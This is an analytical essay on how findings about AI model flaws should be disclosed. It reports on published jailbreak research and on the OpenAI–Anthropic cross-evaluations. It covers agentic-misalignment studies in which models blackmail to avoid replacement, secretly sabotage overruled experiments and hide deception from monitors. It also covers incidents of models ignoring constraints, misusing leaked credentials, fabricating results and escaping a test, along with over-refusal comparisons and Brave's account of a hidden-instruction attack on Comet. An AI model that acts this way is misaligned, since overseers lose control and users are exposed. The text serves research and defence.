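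Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on AI models, have a long record of breaking defences that looked sound. Much of their early work was on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences from the field's top conferences are "regularly broken by variants of known, simple attacks". They found the same problem in language models when they tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

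The team instead adapted its attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power. It also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. Two defences against prompt injection let through as few as 1% of a standard set of known attacks, but an automated attack designed to beat them succeeded more than 95% of the time. The human contestants found hundreds more successful attacks.

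Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a defence by the strongest attacker it might face, including one who knows exactly how it works. They trace this standard to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew its design. A company that tests its safeguards in private, against attacks it already knows, is likely to overrate them, and building a robust defence then "often appears deceptively easy". Outsiders can help correct this overconfidence if they can study the defence and publish attacks on it.

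Publication also lets others reproduce a result, which matters because success rates depend heavily on how responses are graded. Zou and colleagues' release helped Anthropic, one of the companies whose models they had attacked. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic used the same settings to generate new strings, then tested them on the published requests to see whether combining that attack with their own made it more effective. The results were mixed, and Anthropic could get them without asking anyone for access.

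But public attacks can also give defenders false confidence. Nasr and colleagues complain that designers of defences keep testing them against fixed collections of old jailbreaks, or run Zou and colleagues' software without adapting it to the defence in question. They consider the evaluation of language-model defences "strictly worse" in this respect than the field's practice a decade earlier. Their argument supports publishing methods more than publishing prompts. Defenders can use a list of last year's prompts to block those prompts, but they need to understand the method to anticipate new ones. Publishing the method also helps attackers, who need it once the old prompts stop working.

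Another reason for publishing is that attackers may already know about the jailbreak. Zou and colleagues thought that "any dedicated team" could have discovered their technique, which resembled earlier ones. Anthropic expected others to find its attack soon, if they hadn't already, because researchers had previously studied a version with shorter inputs. Neither group had evidence that criminals were using its attack. Still, the expectation was reasonable, because other people had independently found both OpenAI leaks before the Google researchers published.

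Both teams also used timing to justify publishing. Zou and colleagues considered the added harm small "for the time being", since hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread. Anthropic did not think the models of 2024 posed "truly catastrophic risks", and preferred to have the problem studied before more dangerous models arrived. These were good arguments when they were made, but they no longer hold in 2026, so anyone who publishes a jailbreak now needs a different reason. The nonprofit FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that people have already used models to help plan terrorist attacks and design explosive devices.

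Schneier's argument about the pressure of publicity may well apply to models, but the three disclosures provide little support for it, because none documents a rival making a fix under pressure. Anthropic hoped publication would speed up a remedy by getting more researchers to work on it, which is different from embarrassing a slow vendor.

### The case for restraint

Shevlane and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers had borrowed their confidence in openness from computer security without checking that it suited AI. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose largest versions OpenAI withheld in February 2019 for fear of misuse. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, released his own team's model in full and cited information security as a precedent. He wrote that "it is necessary for these tools to be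 accessible" so that researchers could guard against misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe largely accept this reasoning for software, where a patch usually removes the flaw and is easy to distribute. They contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, so publication mostly informed people who couldn't do much about it. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

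Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The same two factors apply to defenders, along with how many more people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how difficult it is to spread. The people who gain most from a dangerous publication are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range the framework calls a "Goldilocks zone".

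How many people can use a published jailbreak depends on what the researchers release. A general description is useful mainly to people with the skill to rebuild the attack. More people can use working code, and anyone who can copy and paste can use a finished prompt for free. This is a serious objection to publishing the jailbreaks themselves, but a much weaker one to reporting that a certain model failed a certain kind of test.

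The rest of the framework gives mixed results for jailbreaks. The developer of a hosted model can protect all of its users at once, but the protection may be partial, and Zou and colleagues were unsure whether their attack had an adequate remedy. Some copies of open-weight models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B will never receive a fix, so a lab that waited until everybody was safe would never publish. It is more practical to wait for the developers who can act, then publish without the details that would do most harm to everyone else.

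Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the popular excuse for publishing that other researchers will soon publish the same thing. If every team reasons this way, everything gets published. They would have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They do, however, treat the claim that attackers will find the technique by themselves as a legitimate consideration.

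Shevlane and Dafoe conclude, tentatively, that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security "in a significant fraction of cases". Advocates of openness had already argued that withholding research is futile, and two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to demonstrate this. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many potential attackers have less talent and computing power than the best-equipped ones, and that many people who can reproduce an idea from a paper would never have thought of it themselves. Their reply seems right for a method like Zou and colleagues', but less convincing for Skeleton Key, which took no software and little technical skill to discover.

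Jailbreaks are easier to address than the misuse Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, because a jailbroken model is a product whose owner can respond to the flaw. They were mainly concerned with AI that imitates people, such as cloned voices and fake news, which exploits social habits that nobody can patch, like trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Their analysis also sets aside benefits unrelated to preventing misuse, though they mention that openness helps outsiders hold labs accountable. When a company advertises its safeguards, customers and governments have an interest in learning that a competitor got past them.

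### Publishing only part of the evidence

Results and prompts differ so much in the harm they can do that a finder may choose to publish the results without the prompts. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) catalogues 41 patterns of risky behaviour in language models. It names the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and provides the scoring rules, but gives the prompts only "in abstracted form". *ADVERSA* took a similar approach. A reader of either learns what kind of weakness to look for, but can't rerun the exact tests and has to trust the researcher's numbers.

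The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, dealt with this difficulty better. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes its automated attack on the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI use to screen harmful requests. UK AISI published the paper on 17 February 2026, after it had told both companies about the attack and both had developed specific mitigations. It released its results, the general approach and advice for defenders, mainly to watch for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. It withheld the attack strings, the code and some details of the algorithm.

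Readers had some reason to believe the result, because both companies confirmed that it was the first attack of its kind they knew of. A researcher at a leading AI company had also reproduced it, but this took several weeks even with UK AISI's help, which suggests that few attackers could rebuild it from the public description alone. Most people who find such flaws will not get this much cooperation. A company has less reason to confirm a competitor's findings than a government tester's, although OpenAI did confirm what Google's researchers found when they measured its models.

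Staged release spreads the decision about what to publish over time. OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and released larger versions over the following months. With a jailbreak, a finder could first announce which models are affected, describe the method once the main developers have defences, and release code last or never. Even the early stages reveal something useful, since, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, a paper published without code often prompts further work that makes the idea easier to use.

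Finders can also give the full evidence to selected people. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study how to detect it. For several months, researchers had to email the team to get the larger versions. A lab could offer a file of prompts to academic reviewers or other developers on similar terms. But somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a company that chooses who may check its claims about a rival could leave out the sceptics, so an independent holder of the files would be more credible.

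When even reviewers can't have the file yet, a cryptographic commitment can prove that it exists. Let *m* be a file containing the prompts, the answers, the version of the model and the grading rules. The finder picks a long random number *r* and publishes

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*)

where ‖ means joining the two end to end. *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly work back from *c* to the file, or construct a different file that produces the same *c*. When the embargo ends, the finder reveals *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c* and see that it matches. The random number is there because a prompt may be short or partly predictable. Without it, a reader could hash one guess after another until the result matched.

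The finder needs to put the commitment *c* in a dated record that it can't later edit. If the file it later reveals matches *c*, the file must have existed by that date, which could settle an argument between two labs over who knew about a jailbreak first. A match doesn't prove that the attack worked, since the finder could have invented the answers before hashing them, so somebody trustworthy still has to run the prompts. The finder could also commit to several contradictory files and later reveal only the convenient one, so it should state in advance how many commitments it has made.

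### How well models resist jailbreaks now

The best safeguards have improved a lot since Zou and colleagues' paper. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that, for some kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, describes what looks like the same improvement, with the time needed rising from about ten minutes to seven hours. UK AISI had still found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

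Protection against jailbreaks varies by subject and by model. According to Davies, getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and Davies attributed the gains in resistance to engineering effort.

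UK AISI's 2026 automated attack showed that even strong filters can fail. People had spent over 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's filters, known as Constitutional Classifiers, with only one complete success. Against these filters, the average score on UK AISI's harmful biology questions was 0% without the attack, 25.5% with it, and 68% with some further prompting. Against the filter that screened requests to GPT-5, the attack's average was 75.6%. The score measures how much specific technical detail an answer contains, so it isn't comparable with Zou and colleagues' success rates.

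The attack cost roughly $330 against Anthropic's filters and $210 against OpenAI's, but these prices are misleadingly low because they leave out months of research. Each attack also took more than 600,000 queries, and the accounts used against OpenAI were exempt from the bans that an ordinary customer would probably have received.

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies with an automated toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using the same toolkit would have to spend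 more than $14,000 to find one.

That estimate is not a guarantee, because FAR.AI held some attacks back and assumed an attacker with little expertise, and Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 shortly after its launch. The low figures also need a caveat, because an attacker would first have to build a comparable toolkit. But some of the techniques that worked came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI thought a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

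This last finding supports both sides of the argument over publication. Jailbreaks that people posted years ago are still useful to attackers, as advocates of restraint would expect. But keeping one more jailbreak secret does little to protect a model that already fails against the public ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes every weakness it found to a known class of attack for which other developers already had defences. Publicising the failure of such a model tells attackers little they couldn't easily find out, and gives its customers a reason to demand better defences.

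A new universal jailbreak for a well-defended model is rare and valuable, and reporting it privately may be enough to get it fixed. UK AISI found one in GPT-5.5 within hours, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*, and OpenAI added further detection systems to GPT-5.6. If the same attack works on both well-defended and weakly defended models, the finder should keep the method secret for as long as the best-defended developer needs, but it can say much sooner that the weaker models failed.

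## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models for deception and misuse

Researchers found the jailbreaks of 2023 and 2024 by attacking the models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement, and also looked for harmful behavior that can occur without an attacker, such as a model lying about its work or blackmailing its employer. Both published their results on 27 August. In 2026 they nearly signed a binding contract for more tests, but dropped it.

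### How the exchange worked

Each company ran its own internal safety tests on models that the other had already released. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) compares Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models alongside its own. o3, o4-mini and both Claude models can reason, or work through a problem in writing before answering, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer directly.

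Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards because these would have interrupted the tests. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* calls this special API access, while OpenAI says it reached Claude through a public API. Both descriptions can be true if Anthropic loosened the filters for OpenAI's testers. Relaxing the safeguards makes sense for studying how a model behaves by itself, but the results overstate what a criminal could have got from the version ordinary customers use.

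OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests in June and July. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, so by publication day it had replaced the models Anthropic criticised. OpenAI's report includes a response to Anthropic's findings, so OpenAI must have seen them before the public did.

### What OpenAI found in Claude

OpenAI's main jailbreak test took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. Each model was scored on the most harmful tenth of its answers. Both Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly the weakest. OpenAI's researchers then read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap between Claude and their own reasoning models came from the automated grader, which mistook tactful refusals for failures more often with Claude. The Claude models did have one real weakness. They sometimes answered a harmful request when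 it was reworded as a question about the past, which o3 resisted better.

Claude did best at following the deploying business's instructions when a user tried to override them. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret. When the business's instructions conflicted with the user's, the Claude models did slightly better than o3. However, OpenAI's testers had written those prompts to make OpenAI's own models fail, which probably helped Claude.

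Anthropic's least flattering results were on factual questions, where the Claude models, without web access, refused to answer as many as 70%. They made few false statements about real people, largely because they answered few of the questions. OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers about people, but also more wrong ones. On a separate set of short questions, Sonnet 4 refused 81% of those about music and got a quarter of the rest right, while Opus 4 refused 62% and got half of the rest right.

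These results don't clearly favor either company's models. On the short questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. In a hypothetical example, two models each get half of their attempted answers right. Over 100 questions, a model that refuses 70 gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and a model that refuses 10 gives 45 of each. The first is better for a user who would act on a wrong answer, and the second is better for a user who can check, so a competitor could present either model's behavior as a flaw.

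OpenAI also tested for scheming, which it defined as taking a forbidden action or lying about it afterwards. With Apollo Research, a firm that studies deception in AI, it had built 13 scenarios in which a model could gain by cheating. In one, a supervisor offers the model access to a powerful tool if the model promises not to use it. In another, the model gets an impossible programming task and can falsely report success. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model and averaged the 13 scheming rates. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, Opus 4 and o4-mini did poorly, and the two companies' models scored almost the same overall.

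Models that behave very differently can have the same average. A model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the other twelve averages about 8%, the same as a model that schemes 8% of the time in all thirteen, but a developer would respond to the two very differently. OpenAI therefore also counted how many scenarios produced no scheming, and how many produced it less than 5% or 50% of the time.

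The most useful finding about Opus 4 was that it tended to deceive without explicitly saying so in its written reasoning. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote that plainly, which makes it easier to monitor. In one scenario, Opus 4 got round a limit on computing power and, when challenged, planned an explanation "without directly admitting to config manipulation". A tester used to another model's habits is more likely to notice this difference, though Anthropic could have found it by itself.

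### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic's tests relied more on simulated conversations. A Claude model acting as an automated investigator ran 50 investigations of each model, with about 100 turns per investigation, and the researchers added hand-built scenarios. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, gives the main results.

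GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users do harm. They gave detailed help with making drugs, developing bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Every model attempted blackmail to keep itself running when the scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. Most were also sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, though o3 was the exception, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Some models even endorsed a simulated user's paranoid delusions, most often GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.

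In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's own Opus 4 on most measures. Opus 4 was slightly more likely than any other model to report its fictional employer's crimes to outsiders without permission. The Claude models were the most successful at secretly carrying out a harmful side task, mainly because they were generally better at long tasks. After allowing for this, o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage. Anthropic was "not acutely concerned" that any of the models would commit serious sabotage or escape control, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

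Anthropic criticized o3 for refusing too often. It wrongly declined in about 4% of some extreme test cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI had found that Claude was the one that refused too often. Both can be right, because OpenAI asked about facts and Anthropic tested requests at the edge of what is acceptable. Which company's models appear to refuse more therefore depends on the test.

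### How the companies answered, and how far the results compare

OpenAI did not dispute any of Anthropic's findings. It replied that they "generally align with our own active research priorities", and that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, hallucinated less and resisted misuse better. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic similarly pointed to its newer model, Claude Opus 4.1. These replies were reassuring about the new models but offered little to customers still using the old ones.

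Both companies warned against ranking the models. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", since each company knew its own models much better than the other's. It had developed most of the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, which might have made them harder for those models than for Claude. Anthropic may have put o3 and o4-mini at a disadvantage by passing instructions to the models as plain text in a way that OpenAI doesn't recommend. Some of Anthropic's tests also depended on writing the start of a model's answer for it, which OpenAI's API doesn't allow outsiders to do.

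Grading was also a problem for both labs. OpenAI's grader made more mistakes about Claude than about OpenAI's models, and Anthropic used Claude to summarise and score most of its results. OpenAI caught many of its grader's errors by reading the answers. A less patient or more self-interested tester would have published the raw scores and reported that Claude was easier to jailbreak.

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on Google's reports to OpenAI and had since moved to Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

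### Testing rivals without an agreement

Two months before the exchange became public, Anthropic had published results on models from many more competitors, apparently without a similar arrangement. Its June 2025 study of agentic misalignment tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, according to the news report *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*. The researchers gave each model access to a fictional company's emails and let it send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that the company plans to replace it and that an executive is having an affair.

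In test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95%, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The scenarios deliberately left the models few options (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). Anthropic knew of no case of a model behaving this way in real use, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

There seems to be no public record that Anthropic told the other developers before it published, or that any of them responded to the findings, though they may have corresponded privately. As with the many-shot jailbreak, Anthropic is hard to accuse of singling out competitors, since its own model had the highest rate. But being open about Claude's result doesn't establish whether the figure for Gemini was fair.

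OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, so Anthropic left them out of the main comparison and tested them on an adapted version. In that version, o3 resorted to blackmail 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. Anthropic deserves credit for noticing the problem, because the original test would have given misleading figures for both. But it had no comparable way to detect a misunderstanding less obvious to an outsider, which the model's developer might have recognised immediately.

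A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is a reasonable aim for research on a neglected risk, but it means the researchers chose the scenario partly for its effect on an audience. This is another reason for care, and a company whose product appears in the scenario can fairly ask to comment.

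In a more careful follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In one scenario, a model working as a research assistant objects to an experiment, its supervisor overrules it, and the experiment is about to start. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although many did so openly.

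Lynch and colleagues developed this scenario by testing versions of it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a model with a low rate may not have been tested on the version most likely to cause the behavior. Twenty runs also leave a wide margin of error. By the statistical method used for the study's charts, 11 secret interferences in 20 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 34% to 74%, and none in 20 with a true rate of up to 16%. The study shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro interferes secretly and repeatedly in this scenario, but it doesn't establish how the other models rank.

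### Why a reply matters more than an embargo

Keeping a flaw secret does less good when the flaw is deceptive behaviour rather than a jailbreak, because there may be no attacker to hide it from. Deceptive behaviour also has no quick patch, and OpenAI's remedy in 2025 was essentially a new model. A lab that waited for a complete fix before disclosing the problem could leave users unaware of it for many months, with little gain in safety.

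The greater danger is that the finding is wrong or misleading. OpenAI could easily verify the leaks that Google's researchers reported, but a claim that a model schemes depends on how researchers interpret its behaviour in an invented situation. The model may have misunderstood the task, as o3 did in the blackmail test, or behaved badly because it recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI saw signs that both o3 and Opus 4 recognised tests. UK AISI later made its test environment realistic enough that models could no longer reliably tell it from real use, but when asked, they could still pick out the tasks designed to test alignment.

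Selecting which transcripts to publish makes the problem worse. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester who tries 200 runs has an 87% chance of finding at least one example (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Publishing only the most alarming transcript would give readers a badly exaggerated idea of the model, even though the transcript is genuine.

The developer can answer many of these doubts better than anyone else. It can rerun the scenario on the exact version tested, look for similar behaviour in real use, and check whether the tester used a setting that customers don't have. These checks needn't take long, since OpenAI found the 2025 tests straightforward to run. The finder therefore mainly owes the developer a chance to check the result and publish a response alongside it. An embargo that lasts until the behaviour disappears would give the developer far more, including the power to delay bad news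 by working slowly.

A reply isn't proof. A developer with an embarrassing result has good reason to say that its model knew it was in a test, so readers need a way to check that claim too. Lynch and colleagues make this possible by putting all their transcripts online. Gemini 3.1 Pro openly suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Those rates are too close, and the numbers too small, to blame the suspicion for the sabotage. Google might still have an explanation, but it would have to account for the 4 runs in which the model sabotaged the experiment without openly suspecting a test.

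A lab that finds a flaw in a rival's model should scrutinize the model it used as a grader just as closely. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. When told that answering "no" would help train the refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6% of the time. When it was told the opposite, its error rate fell to 16.7%. GPT-5.5's error rate under the first prompt was 11.1%, but the transcripts concerned surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, and Claude models may hold stronger views on those subjects.

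This shows that the expected use of a verdict can bias an automated grader. It doesn't show that Claude graded OpenAI's models unfairly in 2025, when the graders were older models doing a different job. Stricter instructions cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but mostly because it more often gave no verdict. A lab that uses its own model to grade a rival's should give the rival the full transcripts, so that the rival can grade them again with a different model or by hand.

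Some findings from these tests do call for an embargo. Anthropic found that GPT-4.1 would help plan an attack with hardly any persuasion. This is closer to a jailbreak than to scheming, because the user is the attacker and the wording is useful to others. In a scenario about financial fraud, Lynch and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 altered company records to protect a dishonest founder in all 20 runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 17. Those rates might be useful to a fraudster, but the report reveals no trick, since the founder simply asked for the changes. A lab should publish such rates after the developer has had time to reply, and withhold any wording that makes a model more dangerous.

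The finder may also have a reason to withhold part of a test from the developer. If a company receives the exact scenario, it can train its model to behave well in that scenario without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but a year later researchers could still find new kinds of misbehaviour in Claude by inventing new scenarios. Nobody has shown that Anthropic trained Claude to pass those particular tests. Still, a finder could reasonably send the developer every scenario it intends to publish and keep a few similar ones to check the fix.

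### The contract that fell through

After a pilot exchange in 2025, the companies considered making the arrangement formal. In 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement. According to a summary of that story by 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), a Chinese financial news site, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding deal earlier in the year. Each company would have tested the other's models for flaws and possible dangers. Each would have had API access to models already on sale, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

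Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned them "for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests two possible reasons. A tester could use the answers to train a cheaper imitation of the rival's model, and a written warning from a competitor could be costly in court. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said that a company that released a model after such a warning would face "enormous" liability.

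Fear of imitation is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because any paying customer can already collect answers from a released model. Liability is a more plausible one, since a company that declines a rival's tests avoids the risk of receiving a report that a plaintiff could later produce in court. Ehsan thinks this makes a voluntary scheme unstable, and that a rule binding every company would remove the advantage of not knowing. But a competitor can still test a public model without a contract and send the developer a report, as Anthropic's 2025 study shows. The developer then gets the same unwelcome report with less say in how the tests work.

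The reported ban on keeping data would have protected trade secrets, and Google's researchers accepted something similar when they deleted the parameters they had extracted from OpenAI's models. But if "data" included the transcripts, the tester would have had to delete the evidence for its findings, and neither the developer nor an outsider could have checked those findings later. A better clause would require the tester to delete confidential material but let both sides, or an independent body, keep the transcripts.

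Limiting the tests to released models meant that any warning would have come after the public had started using the product. The tests would also have missed some of the most serious cases. According to Fortune (2026), the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and a more capable system that OpenAI hadn't released. Under the draft terms, no competitor could have tested the unreleased system. By September, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on steps to address AI safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

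### Would OpenAI's rule for itself be fair to a rival?

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI set out how it would track, investigate and publish misbehaviour by its own models. Under this framework, it can publish an incident before it has explained or fixed the cause. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes the cases OpenAI released alongside the framework, all from unreleased models or training runs. During training, one model wrote itself notes to disregard its constraints, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. Another model searched public code for leaked passwords to a data service and used one it found. When it still couldn't get the earnings figures it was looking for, it made them up.

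OpenAI's reason for publishing was that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". By that reasoning, the public would benefit from early news of deception in Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. It would be odd for OpenAI to insist on publishing its own unexplained incidents but withhold a rival's until the rival had explained them.

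The two situations still differ in who can check the facts and who is harmed by a mistake. OpenAI has the training records and the exact version of its own model, so it can rule out simple errors before it publishes, and any mistake would damage its own reputation. An OpenAI researcher who sees the same behaviour in Claude has only Claude's answers, and a false alarm would hurt Anthropic and might well help OpenAI. The companies that publish least about themselves could also use such a rule to publish freely about everybody else.

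A fair version of the rule would still let the finder publish without an explanation or a fix, as OpenAI was willing to do, but would give the developer a fixed period to reply first. The finder would send the developer the transcripts, model version, settings and grading method, then publish on the agreed date with any reply it had received. The finder should also say how many scenarios it tried before one showed the flaw. If the developer shows that the test was broken, the finder should correct or drop the claim. If the developer says only that it is still investigating, the finder can include that reply and publish.

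Even then, some details of an incident may need ordinary secrecy. The models that broke into Hugging Face used a previously unknown software vulnerability. OpenAI could tell the public at once that its models had escaped a test, but the maker of the vulnerable software needed time to fix it before anyone published the details. Likewise, the owner of a leaked password needs to know about the leak and cancel the password before a report makes it easier to find.

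## Brave reports a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser

In July 2025, Brave reported a prompt injection flaw in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, apparently without the kind of agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Brave makes a competing browser and was building abilities like Comet's into its own AI assistant, Leo. Brave's engineers followed coordinated disclosure, but Perplexity's first fix failed, and so did the one in place when Brave published its findings.

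### What the flaw allowed

Comet's assistant can read web pages, follow links and fill in forms for its user. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Kaul Sahib) explains that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet gave the page's text to its language model without separating it from the user's request. An attacker could therefore give the assistant instructions through a comment on someone else's website. In Brave's demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a Reddit discussion that contained a hidden instruction. The assistant collected the user's email address and a one-time login code from their inbox, then posted both where the attacker could read them and use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

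A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction can only give a bad answer if it has no access to anything else, but a browser assistant can act on any site where its user is logged in, which may include a bank or an employer's systems. Browsers normally rely on the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, to stop one website from reading another's data. The policy restricts websites but not the assistant, which acts as the user and so can copy text from one tab to another.

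Perplexity already knew about this kind of attack. Before launching Comet, it hired a security firm, Trail of Bits, which showed in April 2025 that a malicious page could make Comet's assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker. In Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), Perplexity's security lead credits the audit with helping to "identify and close these gaps before launch". Comet launched on 9 July, and Brave reported the flaw 16 days later. Perplexity may well have blocked the exploits it had seen, but the browser it released still treated page text as instructions.

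### The timeline

Brave's report includes these dates, all in 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave discovers the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges the report and makes a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives one week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave tests again, and the flaw appears to be patched |
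| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| Undated update | Brave finds that the fix is still incomplete and reports the problem again |

Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and that the company had worked with Brave to repair it, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. So the companies agreed that the flaw was real and that they had cooperated, and disagreed only about whether the fix worked. Willison wrote on 25 August that the fixes had been defeated, so Brave probably found the remaining problem within five days of publishing. Brave's timeline doesn't record a later, complete fix. In October, Perplexity's security team described prompt injection more accurately, as "an unsolved problem across the industry".

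### Testing a rival's fix

If Brave hadn't retested the first fix, it would have had to rely on Perplexity's claim that the attack no longer worked. A competitor is well placed to retest a fix because it understands the product and has a strong incentive to find failures. But a retest that finds nothing is weak evidence that the fix works. Opera, another browser maker, reproduced a similar attack on its own product in only 10% of attempts. At that rate, a tester would need 29 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work. Brave didn't say how many attempts it made on 13 August.

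When checking a fix, the finder should try variations as well as the original attack, because the fix could depend on the attack's wording. One of Trail of Bits' exploits contained accidental spelling mistakes, and when the testers corrected them, Comet's assistant recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. The finder should tell the developer which versions still work and publish the number of attempts.

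When Brave announced its publication date, its most recent recorded test had failed. The successful test came two days later. The deadline may have hurried Perplexity, but the timeline doesn't show when Perplexity made its second fix, or whether Brave would have waited if the second test had failed too. Publishing on 20 August was reasonable given what Brave knew. However, Brave published more detail than it needed to, setting out the demonstration step by step, including a way round a login safeguard. When the fix proved incomplete, those details were already public. Brave could have told users what an attacker could do and how to protect themselves, which they needed to know, while withholding the working steps for longer.

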